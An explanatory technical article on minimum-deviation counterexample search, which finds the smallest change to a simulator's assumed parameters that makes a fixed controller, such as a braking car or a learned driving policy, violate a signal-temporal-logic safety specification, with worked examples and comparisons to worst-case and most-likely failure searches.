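# Minimum-deviation counterexample search: finding the smallest parameter change that breaks a safety specification

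## The problem: a fixed controller, assumed parameters and the closest failure

Minimum-deviation counterexample search is a method for testing the controllers of physical systems such as cars, drones and robots. A controller is the program that reads the sensors and issues the commands. Engineers often build it in a simulator, which has to assume values for friction, mass, sensor delay and many other quantities. The search looks for the smallest change to these values that makes the controller break a stated safety requirement. It returns the changed values and a simulated run in which the controller fails.

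The method is one of several simulation-based tests for cyber-physical systems, in which software and machinery interact over time. Other tests search for any failure, or for the most severe one. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) formally states the closest-failure problem for learned controllers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually settles on a strategy, or policy. The policy is often a neural network, so an engineer can't tell by inspecting it what it will do on a road more slippery than the simulated one.

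### The reality gap

No simulator matches the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the simulated and real environments the *reality gap*, and the difference between a given policy's average reward in simulation and in reality the *performance gap*. Unlike the reality gap, the performance gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator, because the same modelling error can affect two policies from the same simulator very differently.

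Wrong parameter values are one source of the reality gap. A simulator needs values for friction, aerodynamic drag, mass and inertia, and some of these are hard to measure or drift as the machine ages. Other errors come from the structure of the model. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators simplify contact between surfaces, treat robot links as perfectly rigid when real ones bend, and rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage directly lowers the torque a motor can deliver. Training can widen the gap, because a policy may earn its high score in simulation by exploiting such errors.

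They also point out that engineers can't remove the reality gap entirely and don't have to. A policy transfers well if it copes with the differences that remain. This leaves the question of how large a difference the finished controller can cope with.

Average reward is a poor way to answer that. A vehicle that earns 99% of its full reward in the real world might lose the other 1% by crashing in one run out of a hundred, and a safety requirement is meant to rule out that crash. Zhang and colleagues add that some requirements are awkward to express as rewards, especially those with a deadline, such as stopping within the next three seconds. They therefore test the controller against an explicit specification instead of the reward.

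### A system with parameters

The reality gap is hard to measure directly, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with k adjustable parameters. Let M be a system and π a finished controller, which maps each system state to an action. Each list δ of parameter values defines a version of the system, M^δ. All versions have the same possible states and actions. The parameters change how the system moves from one state to the next when the controller acts, and they can also change the distribution of starting states.

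The *nominal parameters* δ0 are the values the designer assumed. Any other setting δ is a *deviation*, and its size is its distance from δ0. The *parameter domain* is the set of deviations allowed in the search.

The controller π stays the same throughout the test, so an engineer may not retune it for each new value of δ. If its software estimates friction on the road and adjusts the braking, that adjustment rule is part of π and the test covers it too.

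A deviation can represent quite different things. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the parameters for a cart that balances a pole are the two masses, the length of the pole and the strength of the push. For a lunar lander, they are wind, turbulence and gravity. For a car with adaptive cruise control, they are the car's own mass and the maximum acceleration and braking of the car ahead, so some of these parameters describe another driver's behaviour. Their running example, CarRun, is a small simulated racing car that must stay between two boundaries without going too fast. Its two parameters multiply the steering and speed commands. They represent how inexactly real actuators carry out commands, rather than a physical constant like friction.

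That substitution is useful, but the search can only explore errors that somebody has expressed as parameters. If a robot arm bends under load and the simulator has no parameter for bending (or for anything that imitates its effect), no value of δ will reproduce the resulting failure.

### A braking car

In a simple constructed example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s when its controller receives the signal to stop. The controller brakes fully, the brakes take hold after a delay τ, and the car must stop within 45 m of where the signal arrived.

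During the delay the car covers 20τ metres. After that, tyres with friction coefficient μ slow it at 9.8μ metres per second squared, and a car at 20 m/s that slows at this rate needs another 20²/(2 · 9.8 · μ) metres to stop. The requirement therefore holds exactly when

20τ + 400/(2 · 9.8 · μ) ≤ 45.

The designer assumed a friction of μ = 0.8 and a delay of τ = 0.5 s, so δ0 is the pair (0.8, 0.5). At these values the car travels 10 m during the delay and about 25.5 m under braking. It stops after about 35.5 m, with 9.5 m to spare.

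If the delay stays at 0.5 s, 35 m remain for braking, so friction can fall to 400/(2 · 9.8 · 35), which is about 0.583 or 27% below its nominal value. If friction stays at 0.8, about 19.5 m remain for travel during the delay, so the delay can rise to about 0.97 s, or 95% above nominal.

Changing both parameters together can violate the specification even when each stays within its own limit. The car stops safely after 41.4 m at a friction of 0.65 and the nominal delay, and after 39.5 m at a delay of 0.7 s and the nominal friction. With both changes, it stops after 45.4 m, which violates the specification.

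| Setting | Friction μ | Delay τ (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin to 45 m (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.80 | 0.50 | 35.5 | 9.5 |
| Friction alone, at its limit | 0.583 | 0.50 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Delay alone, at its limit | 0.80 | 0.97 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Both changed moderately | 0.65 | 0.70 | 45.4 | −0.4 |
| Both changed a lot | 0.40 | 1.00 | 71.0 | −26.0 |

This example is much easier than a real case because one line of algebra gives the whole *failure boundary*, the surface (here a curve) that separates tolerated deviations from violating ones. We have no such formula for a neural network steering a simulated vehicle, so the engineer can only choose a δ, run the simulator and check whether the run violates the specification.

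### Requirements as formulas

The requirement must be stated precisely so that the search can automatically check whether a run is a failure. It is usually written in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples that cover most of what a newcomer needs.

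One specification requires a vehicle to be less than 10 feet from its goal at some moment in the next 100 seconds. In STL this is ◇[0,100] (d_goal < 10), where the diamond means "eventually" and the brackets hold the time window.

The other requires that two aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally (d_h) and less than 100 feet apart vertically (d_v) at the same time. They may come within 500 feet of each other horizontally as long as one is at least 100 feet above the other. In STL this is □ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100), where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

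A run either satisfies such a formula or it doesn't, but this verdict is too coarse for a search. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) give the example of the inequality x ≤ c, where a yes/no verdict treats a value just over c the same as one far over c, although a tiny change to the system might fix the first. They therefore compute a *robustness value* ρ, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and whose size is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

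The computation starts with the simplest parts of the formula, the predicates, and works outwards. Each predicate compares a function f of the measured quantities with zero.

| Part of the formula | Its robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| Predicate f ≥ 0 | the value of f at time t |
| not φ | the robustness value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
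| always φ, over a time window | the lowest robustness value of φ in the window |

"Eventually φ" is the same as "not always not φ", so its robustness value is the highest robustness value of φ in the window. For the vehicle above, that is the largest value of 10 − d_goal within 100 seconds. If the vehicle's closest distance to the goal in that time is 4 feet, ρ is 6, and if it is 25 feet, ρ is −15.

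The separation requirement uses all four rules. The predicate d_h < 500 has the value 500 − d_h, and d_v < 100 has the value 100 − d_v. "And" takes the smaller of the two. "Not" reverses the sign, which turns the result into the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. "Always" then takes the lowest figure over time. Here is a short (invented) encounter with one measurement every ten seconds:

| Time (s) | d_h (ft) | d_v (ft) | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger of the two |
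|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 50 | 1,500 | −50 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 900 | 80 | 400 | −20 | 400 |
| 20 | 480 | 130 | −20 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 700 | 160 | 200 | 60 | 200 |

The lowest entry in the last column is 30, so the robustness value of the encounter is 30 feet. At 20 seconds the aircraft were too close horizontally, but their vertical separation exceeded the minimum by 30 feet. If d_v had been 90 feet then, the entry would have been −10 and the encounter would have violated the specification by 10 feet.

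Donzé and Maler also state that if the robustness value has size r, every other signal whose predicate values differ from the original ones by less than r at every moment gets the same verdict. In the encounter, measurement errors below 30 feet in either separation can't turn the satisfied requirement into a violated one.

That guarantee applies to the signal, not to the parameters. For the braking car, the requirement is □(45 − x ≥ 0), where x is the distance covered since the signal to stop. The car doesn't reverse, so 45 − x is lowest at the end of the run, and the robustness value is 45 m minus the stopping distance. At the nominal parameters it is 9.5 m. Nobody could tell from this figure that friction can fall by 27% or that the delay can almost double. Converting metres of margin into changes in friction or delay requires the car's dynamics, and for a learned controller it has to be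 done by simulation.

The robustness value also has some awkward properties. In the encounter, it depends only on the situation at 20 seconds, so moderate changes at the other three moments leave it at 30. It compares feet of horizontal distance directly with feet of vertical distance, and would do the same with metres and radians in a formula that mixed them. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large numerical values can dominate it for this reason. When the value is exactly zero, its sign doesn't show whether the run satisfies the specification, so a convention is needed. Zhang and colleagues count such a run as satisfying it.

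### Ordinary falsification

*Falsification* is the search for a run that violates the specification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) states the problem in its standard form. A model maps a starting state and an input signal to an output signal, and the task is to find a starting state and a permitted input signal whose output violates the formula. Tools commonly search by minimising ρ. They try an input, compute ρ, and use the result to choose a next input that may push ρ below zero.

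The approach needs some care because ρ is built from nested minima and maxima over the output of a complicated simulation. As a function of the input, it generally has kinks and many local minima, so methods that need no derivatives are widely used, as *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* notes.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks from the field's yearly tool competition. In one, a model of a car with automatic transmission must keep its speed below 120 for the first 20 seconds, and the tools choose the throttle and brake over time to try to break that limit. In another, an F-16 fighter with a ground-avoidance system must keep its altitude above zero for 15 seconds, and the tools choose only the initial roll, pitch and yaw. Typical tools stop as soon as they detect an input that falsifies the requirement,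 regardless of how far that input is from ordinary operation.

In these benchmarks the search varies what happens to the system but leaves the designers' model of it unchanged. Another line of work varies the parameters to find values that satisfy the specification. In *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) look for masses, dimensions and control gains that guarantee a quadrotor will stay below 1.4 m, keep above 0.9 m after the first second and meet a limit on its vertical speed near the end. A designer is free to choose these parameters, whereas those in minimum-deviation search are typically facts about the world, or about the machine as built, that the designer may have got wrong.

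### Tolerance and the nearest violation

Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of variation. Their definitions build on whether the system with parameters δ, controlled by π, satisfies the specification φ. If it does, the controller *tolerates* the deviation δ.

A single δ usually allows many runs, because starting states vary and the system may have random elements such as gusts of wind. The definition therefore has to specify how many of these runs must satisfy φ. Zhang and colleagues use *strict satisfaction*, which requires every possible run to have a robustness value of at least zero, so one violating run is a failure even if it is very unlikely.

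The *tolerance set* is the set of all deviations under which the controller still satisfies the specification. Zhang and colleagues define it as the largest set of parameter values that all pass the strict test. This set is unique because each δ passes or fails independently of the others.

To turn the test into a number, they take the lowest robustness value over all runs that are possible at δ:

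Γ(δ) = the minimum of ρ over all runs of M^δ under the control of π.

If Γ(δ) is negative, some run violates the specification, so the controller doesn't tolerate δ. If Γ(δ) is zero or positive, no run violates it. Computing Γ(δ) for a fixed δ is an ordinary falsification problem.

The braking car has a single run for each setting, so Γ is just the margin in the last column of its table:

Γ(μ, τ) = 45 − 20τ − 400/(2 · 9.8 · μ).

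If the car could start at any speed from 18 to 20 m/s, each setting would have many possible runs, and Γ would be the smallest margin among them. The worst run here is obviously the one that starts at 20 m/s, so the formula would stay the same. For a neural network, the worst starting condition is rarely obvious, and finding it requires a separate search.

Strict satisfaction is too demanding for some models. If the simulator adds Gaussian noise to the position sensor, for example, the noise is unbounded, so some run may contain an error large enough to cause a crash even at the nominal parameters. Taken literally, the definition would then give an empty tolerance set and put the nearest failure at distance zero. The definition is informative when the disturbances are bounded, or when the designer only wants to know what a search with a realistic budget can find. Zhang and colleagues mention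 probabilistic requirements as a possible extension, which their framework allows through other choices of Γ.

Ideally one would compute the entire tolerance set. Zhang and colleagues consider this intractable for a learned controller in a random environment: someone would have to prove, for each of infinitely many settings, that no violating run exists, and the set may have any shape, including one with dents or separate pieces. They settle for a narrower problem. Given a domain of deviations, find the δ that minimises

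‖δ − δ0‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0.

The double bars stand for the distance between the two settings. Zhang and colleagues allow any of the standard p-norms (p = 2 gives the ordinary straight-line distance). The choice of norm and units can change which failure is nearest. A solution is called a *nearest violation*, or minimum-deviation counterexample, and its distance from δ0 is the *minimum deviation distance* d*.

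### Any failure, the worst failure, the nearest failure

Other searches can use the same parameters and the same Γ, but they give very different answers. For the braking car, suppose the domain covers friction from 0.3 to 1.0 and delay from 0.2 s to 1.5 s.

A search for any violation may stop at the first setting it finds with a negative Γ. That could be a friction of 0.4 with a delay of 1 s, where the car needs 71 m to stop, or a setting close to the failure boundary, depending on which the search tries first. Either way, the designer gets one example of a failure in the domain.

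A search for the lowest Γ instead ends at the corner of the domain with the least friction and the longest delay. There the car needs about 98 m to stop and overshoots the limit by 53 m. This result depends heavily on the domain's bounds. If the domain extends down to a friction of 0.2, the worst setting moves to the new corner and the overshoot grows to about 87 m, although the car has not changed.

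The nearest violation doesn't move when the domain grows in this way, because the new settings are all farther from δ0 than the friction limit of 0.583. Its location does depend on how the designer measures distance. The designer has to defend that choice, but it is at least a choice about what counts as a small error, not about how wide to set the outer limits.

The problems differ mathematically as well. A search for the lowest Γ has one objective, so one can combine the parameters, the starting state and the inputs into a single list of unknowns and minimise ρ over all of them. Zhang and colleagues note that existing falsification tools can do this. A search for the nearest violation has two conflicting goals, because a smaller deviation usually means a higher Γ. At a friction of 0.4 and the nominal delay, the braking car misses its limit by 16 m. As friction rises back towards 0.583,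 the deviation and the violation both shrink, until the violation disappears.

Zhang and colleagues describe the task as a two-level problem in the published version of their paper (2025). An *outer search* moves through the deviations, and for each one, an *inner search* looks for a violating run. Only the outer search uses distance.

### Why the minimum is usually out of reach

Taken literally, the problem of finding the nearest violation often has no solution. In the braking example, the car stops after exactly 45 m when friction is 400/686 (about 0.58309), and the requirement permits this. At 0.583 the car overshoots by about 5 mm, which is a violation. At 0.58305 it still overshoots, by about 2 mm, and this value is closer to the nominal one. There is always another violating value between the current one and the limit, and the limit itself is safe.

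The same thing happens whenever Γ is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in δ makes only a small change in Γ. If Γ(δ) is below zero, Γ stays below zero in a small neighbourhood of δ, so the violating set is open and doesn't contain its boundary. A short enough step from any violating δ towards δ0 gives another violation, provided the step stays inside the domain. The distances to violations therefore get arbitrarily close to d* without reaching it. d* is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of these distances, and the point at that distance lies on the failure boundary, where Γ is zero.

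This matters little in practice. A search can return a violation whose distance is within a small tolerance of d*, or the designer can require a violation of a minimum size, say Γ(δ) ≤ −0.1 m. The settings that meet this condition include their own boundary, so a closest one exists as long as the domain is closed and bounded and contains at least one of them. For the braking car with the delay held at 0.5 s, the closest setting is a friction of about 0.5814.

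Γ may not be continuous, however. A wheel may just clear a kerb at one setting and strike it at the next, or a gearbox may shift at one speed but not at a very slightly lower one. Γ can then jump from well above zero to well below it. The nearest violation may lie at such a jump, with no mild failures near the boundary to indicate that it is close.

### What d* measures

Geometrically, d* is the radius of the largest ball around δ0 that contains no violation, where a ball is the set of all settings closer to δ0 than a given distance. (Under some norms, a ball has corners.) Every deviation in the domain that is smaller than d* is safe, whatever its direction. A deviation larger than d* may or may not be safe, and d* alone doesn't determine which.

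The tolerance set can extend far beyond the ball. If we measure each parameter of the braking car as a fraction of its nominal value, the failure from friction alone lies at a distance of 0.271, so d* is at most 0.271 under any of the p-norms. A combination of less friction and more delay might fail at a slightly smaller distance. But a car with the nominal friction and a delay of 0.95 s stops in time, after 44.5 m, even though its deviation is 0.9, more than three times as large. In this model, more friction together with a shorter delay never causes a failure, however large the change, but the ball extends only to d* in that direction too.

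The boundary is easy to draw for the braking car, but a learned controller may fail in a narrow band of settings and work again beyond it, or fail in an isolated pocket surrounded by tolerated settings. Two controllers can have the same d* even if one fails almost everywhere outside the ball and the other fails only in one small region just outside it.

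## Why the nearest failure tells a designer more than a distant one

Because d* leaves out much of what happens outside the ball, a designer needs a reason to care about it. Zhang and colleagues mainly argue that small deviations are more likely in practice and that engineers don't design controllers for arbitrarily large ones. Other reasons concern what a redesign can fix, how to compare controllers, and whether a test scenario is believable. Each of these reasons depends on an assumption that holds only for some systems.

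### Are small deviations more likely?

Engineers usually choose nominal values because they expect the real ones to be close. If they're right, friction 5% below its nominal value should occur more often than friction 50% below it, so the nearest failure is more likely to occur in operation than a distant one.

The nearest failure is the most likely one if the probability of a setting falls steadily with distance from δ0, at the same rate in every direction, but often it doesn't. For the braking car, friction alone causes a failure at 27% below nominal and delay alone at 95% above. Suppose the car only runs on a dry test track, where friction has a standard deviation of 0.04, while the delay has a standard deviation of 0.2 s because the on-board computer is sometimes busy. If both vary normally, friction falls below its limit about 3 times in 100 million, and the delay exceeds its limit a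 little under 1% of the time, so the delay failure is about 300,000 times as likely even though it is more than three times as far from nominal.

Even with a single parameter, a nearer failure can be less likely than a more distant one. A car driven all year may meet friction near 0.8 on dry roads and near 0.3 on snow, but seldom anything in between. A failure at 0.3 is then more common than one at 0.55, even though 0.55 is closer to the dry-road value.

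The number of parameters also matters. If 20 parameters have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the real system's straight-line distance from δ0 is typically around 4.5 and almost never below 1, because all 20 errors are unlikely to be small at once. A failing setting at distance 1 has a higher probability density than any farther out, but the real system will hardly ever be that close to δ0.

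A designer who knows how the parameters vary can build that knowledge into the distance measure, or search directly for the most likely failure under a probability model. Corso and colleagues treat the second task separately from ordinary falsification. The probability model requires data or expert judgement. Without one, a distance scaled to roughly plausible errors is a reasonable substitute, but the argument that nearer failures are more likely is then only as good as the scaling.

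### Failures that no controller could avoid

Some distant failures are physically unavoidable. Even if the brakes took hold instantly, the car in the example couldn't stop within 45 m at any friction below about 0.454. At a friction of 0.2 it would need 102 m. Any controller would fail there, so the designer learns nothing about whether this one is good.

Searching close to nominal helps a designer find violations that a different controller could avoid. Let D be the distance from δ0 to the closest setting at which every possible controller fails. No controller can have a d* larger than D. If a controller's d* is smaller than D, then for any violation closer than D, some other controller would avoid it, though that controller may do worse elsewhere. For a violation farther out, there may be no controller that avoids it. If d* equals D, no change to the controller can increase d*, and the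 designer has to change the tyres, the speed or something else.

Whether a better controller could lower the friction limit of 0.583 depends on how much of the 0.5 s delay belongs to the controller. The braking car already brakes fully, so if the delay is in the hydraulics, no controller can do better at that delay. If the delay is mostly computing time, faster software could lower the limit towards 0.454.

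Unavoidable failures can be common. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) compares three programs that direct two other cars to cause collisions with a self-driving car on a simulated highway. At a target speed of 60 mph, only 24% to 40% of the collisions were avoidable, depending on the program. A collision counted as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the self-driving car had at least 5 m of room to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The paper computes the stopping distance as v²/(2 · 6.5) + 1.5 m, which is the braking formula from the example with a fixed deceleration and a small margin. At 60 mph, this is about 57 m.

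When Ghazal and colleagues lowered the car's target speed by 20%, the share of collisions that were avoidable rose to about 80% for two of the programs and stayed at 31% for the third. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) reports far fewer unavoidable collisions, in 141 of 3,730 simulated runs, or just under 4%. The share therefore varies widely with the road, the speed and the search program. Ghazal and colleagues also describe their test as a rough proxy, with thresholds they picked themselves. Their figures show that a search for collisions can return mostly unavoidable ones, but not that a nearest-failure search would return fewer, because none of their three programs minimises the distance from ordinary traffic.

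*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for avoidable failures. It gives each moment of simulated traffic a feasibility score, which is negative when no combination of braking and steering could prevent a collision. During the search, a neural network learns a second score that estimates how likely the driving software is to crash. The search looks for high risk while keeping feasibility above a threshold. It therefore concentrates on situations that the software fails to handle even though a collision is physically avoidable, and Ruan, Wang and colleagues argue that these reveal the most about the software's weaknesses.

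For the braking car, avoidable failures would lie between the controller's own failure boundary and the limit that applies to every controller. A nearest-failure search approaches this region from δ0. A search can also approach it from the far side, by pushing scenarios towards the physical limit without using the risk score, but Ruan and colleagues found that this produces a narrow set of extreme cases. On their measure of how much of the region the scenarios cover, this approach scored 0.084 in a red-light scenario and 0.133 in a right-turn scenario, against 0.209 and 0.351 with both scores. Their method doesn't measure distance from nominal conditions, so their results support the argument for looking for avoidable failures but don't show whether searching for the nearest failure is the best way to find them.

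The unavoidable failures can also be worth keeping. At a friction of 0.437, the car can't stop within 45 m, whatever its reaction time. With the 0.5 s delay it passes the 45 m mark at 10 m/s, and with no delay it would pass at 3.8 m/s. If a wall stood there, that difference would matter a lot, even though both runs violate the specification.

### Close failures or harmful ones first

Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should deal with deviations near the nominal parameters before those farther away, because making a controller more tolerant takes substantial resources. Ruan and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that heavy training on extreme cases can make a driving system worse in ordinary ones. By definition, d*, the distance from the nominal parameters to the nearest violation, also can't grow until that violation is removed, whatever improves farther out.

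However, a close failure may be harmless. Suppose an obstacle stands at the 45 m mark. At a friction of 0.583, the car hits it at 0.25 m/s, which would barely scratch a bumper. At 0.4, it hits at 11.2 m/s, with about 2,000 times the energy. Close failures are often mild because the violation usually shrinks with the deviation. Zhang and colleagues count finding small deviations that barely violate the specification as a success, and criticise a simpler search for missing them.

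A designer can partly repair this by writing severity into the specification. Instead of the nearest setting at which the car touches the obstacle, the search can look for the nearest one at which it hits harder than some chosen speed. With the delay fixed at 0.5 s, the limits are:

| Car hits the obstacle at more than | Friction must fall below | Change from nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.583 | −27% |
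| 5 m/s | 0.547 | −32% |
| 10 m/s | 0.437 | −45% |
| 15 m/s | 0.255 | −68% |

The first two rows are close together. A road only slightly more slippery turns the nearest failure from a scratched bumper into a collision at 5 m/s, so a designer would be wrong to dismiss it. For another controller, the gap might be much wider, and the nearest failure might deserve a low priority.

Fixing the nearest failures first makes sense as long as harm doesn't grow faster with distance than likelihood falls. If a distant failure is 100 times rarer than a close one but 1,000 times as harmful, it contributes ten times as much to the expected harm.

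### Ranking two controllers

The distance to the nearest failure gives a team a single number for comparing two controllers or checking whether the latest round of training helped. The comparison is fair only if the specification, nominal parameters, domain and distance function are the same for both controllers.

Even then, two controllers with the same d* can differ enormously. Consider two parameters whose deviations each run from −1 to 1, so that the domain is a square of area 4, and two invented controllers:

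| Controller | Where it fails | d* | Share of the domain it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | everywhere outside a disc of radius 0.25 around nominal | 0.25 | 4.9% |
| B | only inside a disc of radius 0.05, centred 0.30 from nominal | 0.25 | 99.8% |

If B's pocket of failures moved 0.01 closer to nominal, A would rank higher even though it fails in 95% of the domain. Few engineers would choose A unless they were very sure all real deviations would stay below 0.25.

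Ranking by the tolerated share also has a problem, because the share depends on the domain's bounds. If the designer narrows the range of each deviation to ±0.5, A's share rises from about 5% to about 20%, although the controller is the same. It seems best to report both numbers, along with the limit for each parameter separately. With only two parameters, it's possible to map the whole domain. Zhang and colleagues did this to illustrate their results, dividing each domain into a 20 × 20 grid and running a falsification search in all 400 cells. With four parameters, the same resolution would take 160,000 searches.

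Ranking controllers also requires a reliable estimate of d*, since a search may miss the closest violation. Zhang and colleagues compared three search methods, which found minimum distances of 0.143, 0.102 and 0.068 for one controller in their benchmark. The estimates for two controllers could easily differ by that much because of the search alone, so a fair comparison must at least use the same method and simulation budget for both.

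### Small edits to recorded traffic

Test engineers can also start from a recording of real traffic and alter it until the car under test crashes. The argument is that if the change is small, the result still looks like something that could have happened, so a designer can't dismiss it as artificial.

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes targeted changes of this kind to scenes that ended safely. Its program picks out the road user whose behaviour did most to keep the scene safe, such as a driver who waited at a junction. When a candidate's path crosses the tested car's, the program divides their relative speed by the sum of half a second and the gap between their arrival times. A high score means that a fast crossing was safe only because of timing.

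The program then generates new movements for every road user with a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into plausible trajectories. During this refinement, the program pulls the chosen road user towards the point of conflict and shrinks the gap between the arrival times, while penalizing jerky motion. It steers nobody else directly, and the other vehicles react as the model has learned from real traffic.

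Jing and colleagues tested the program on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, against five other generators. These are the averages for simulations of 8 to 10 seconds:

| Generator | Collision rate | Average displacement from the recording (m) | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 | 1.9% |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 | 0.8% |
| VAE | 13.3% | 3.09 | 1.0% |
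| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 | 2.3% |
| CTG++ | 3.7% | 2.96 | 0.2% |
| CTG | 2.0% | 2.48 | 0.2% |

CounterScene caused the most collisions with the least displacement. The choice of road user seems to account for much of the small displacement. When Jing and colleagues varied only this choice, their rule gave an average displacement of 0.72 m and a collision rate of 11%. Choosing at random or by one of two simpler rules gave 1.00 to 1.04 m and 8% to 10%.

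The advantage was less clear on nuPlan, a second dataset that none of the generators had seen in training. After 7 seconds, CounterScene and CCDiff had the same collision rate (40.2%), and CounterScene had moved the traffic less (2.02 m against 2.53 m). But CounterScene had caused collisions in fewer scenes than CCDiff after 3 seconds (5.4% against 14.1%) and after 5 seconds (22.8% against 28.3%).

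These results only weakly support the claim that small edits keep a scenario believable. Jing and colleagues measure realism mainly by displacement from the recording, averaged over all road users, so a low value shows that the edit was small but not that small edits are realistic. The off-road rate is a more independent check, and CounterScene ranks fifth out of six on it. None of their measures involves people judging whether the traffic looks real.

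The program doesn't look for the smallest edit either. Its guidance doesn't penalize moving away from the recording, and it keeps the most dangerous of 16 attempts per scene. The collision rates are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives the full system's rate at 10 seconds as 26% in one table and 32% in another. The experiment does show that changing one well-chosen road user can cause a crash while the traffic as a whole stays fairly close to the recording.

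A smaller change isn't always more believable. Moving a recorded car half a metre sideways is a small edit, but it makes the scene impossible if the car now overlaps a parked van. Snow greatly changes the grip of every car in the scene, yet it is realistic.

### When the distant failures matter more

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong with a system and how bad each outcome would be, so they have to look beyond the nearest failure and include those that no controller could prevent. For example, no controller can stop the braking car within 45 m from 20 m/s at a friction of 0.2, but with the same delay the car could stop in that distance from about 12 m/s. Engineers learn nothing about the controller from such a failure, but it can still justify a lower speed limit on ice or a ban on driving there.

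Another reason to search far from nominal is that some severe failures occur in rare conditions. The nearest violation may be a light contact in common conditions, while a distant one may kill someone in conditions that occur once in ten years. If the two have different causes, studying the first won't reveal the cause of the second.

The most basic objection to nearness is that the nominal values may be wrong. If the true values lie at a distance e from δ0, the region without failures around them is guaranteed to extend only to d* − e, and if e is as large as d* there is no guarantee at all. Suppose the road where the braking car will drive has a typical friction of 0.65 instead of 0.8. With the delay at 0.5 s, friction then has to fall by only 0.067 to cause a failure, not by 0.217 as the designer believes. This weakness is awkward because doubt about the simulator's parameters is the reason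 for running the search. The method works well when the designer roughly trusts the nominal values and wants to know how wrong they can be before the specification fails. If they are little more than guesses, it is better to measure them more accurately or search the whole plausible range.

### Choosing a search

Early in development, when the controller still fails often, a search for any failure is usually enough. It takes little computation, and the first few violations tend to expose coding errors or a badly written specification. Once the controller passes at the nominal parameters, the nearest failure becomes more useful because it shows how far the parameters can move from those values before the controller violates the specification.

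The choice between searching for the nearest failure and the worst one depends largely on whether the designer can set a limit on deviations in advance. Let W(r) be the lowest value of Γ at any setting within a distance r of δ0. W(r) never rises as r grows, and d* is the distance at which it first drops below zero. A designer who knows that deviations will never exceed some r can search for the worst case within that limit, which shows whether W(r) is negative and how severe the violation can get. A designer who can't set a limit can look for d* first and then ask people who know the hardware or the road whether a deviation of that size is realistic.

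Worst-case search also suits requirements that set the range in advance, such as a contract requiring a robot to work with any load up to 10 kg. A failure at 2 kg matters no more than one at 9 kg, because either breaches the contract.

If good data exist on how the parameters vary, the most likely failure is a better target than the nearest one. Deciding whether to put the system into service requires an estimate of how often it will fail, and Corso and colleagues list this as a separate task for that reason. Stanford AI Lab recommends importance sampling for it, which deliberately generates failures more often than they would occur in service and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Neither d* nor the worst case can replace that estimate. Controller B has a failure quite close to nominal, but it would fail only about twice in a thousand times if all deviations in its domain were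 equally likely.

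## How scaling and the choice of norm change which failure is nearest

The braking car fails once friction alone has fallen by about 0.217 or the delay alone has risen by about 0.474 s. The friction failure is nearer if these numbers are compared directly, but converting the delay to minutes gives 0.0079, which makes the delay failure nearer. A raw distance that mixes units is therefore meaningless, because a change of units can reverse the order while the car stays the same.

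The usual remedy is to divide each change by a reference amount in the same unit. If s_i is the divisor for parameter i, its scaled deviation is

z_i = (δ_i − δ0_i) / s_i.

Dividing each parameter's error by a scale cancels the units, but the engineer still has to choose the scales. If they divide friction errors by 0.1 and delay errors by 0.2 s, an error of 0.1 in friction counts as much as an error of 0.2 s in delay.

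### Choosing the divisors

The simplest divisor is the nominal value, which turns every deviation into a percentage. This assumes that a 10% error is equally large for every parameter, which is often wrong. A busy computer can easily double a delay, while the mass of an empty car hardly varies. The percentage is also undefined when the nominal value is zero, as it may be for wind or sensor bias. For some quantities the zero is a convention, so the percentage depends on the scale. A rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is 50% in Celsius, 26% in Fahrenheit and 3.4% in kelvin.

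Another common divisor is the width of the parameter domain. It works even when the nominal value is zero, and no scaled deviation can exceed 1. However, it assumes that the bounds were all chosen with equal care. If an engineer takes the friction range from road measurements but lets the delay run up to 2 s to be safe, deviations in the delay will look small because the divisor is so large.

Engineering tolerances are usually a better choice where they exist. If a supplier promises a delay within ±0.1 s of the stated value, 0.1 s is the natural unit for errors in the delay. This assumes that all the tolerances express about the same level of confidence, but one supplier may test every part and reject those outside the tolerance, while another only describes a typical part. If the engineer has enough data to calculate standard deviations, she can divide by those instead, and the distance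 then begins to indicate how probable a deviation is.

Logarithmic scaling suits quantities that act by multiplication, but it requires positive values. The scaled deviation is ln(δ_i/δ0_i), so halving a value and doubling it count as equally large changes. On a percentage scale, they count as 50% and 100%. For the braking car, the delay failure is 3.5 times as far from nominal as the friction failure in percentages, but only 2.1 times as far in logarithms.

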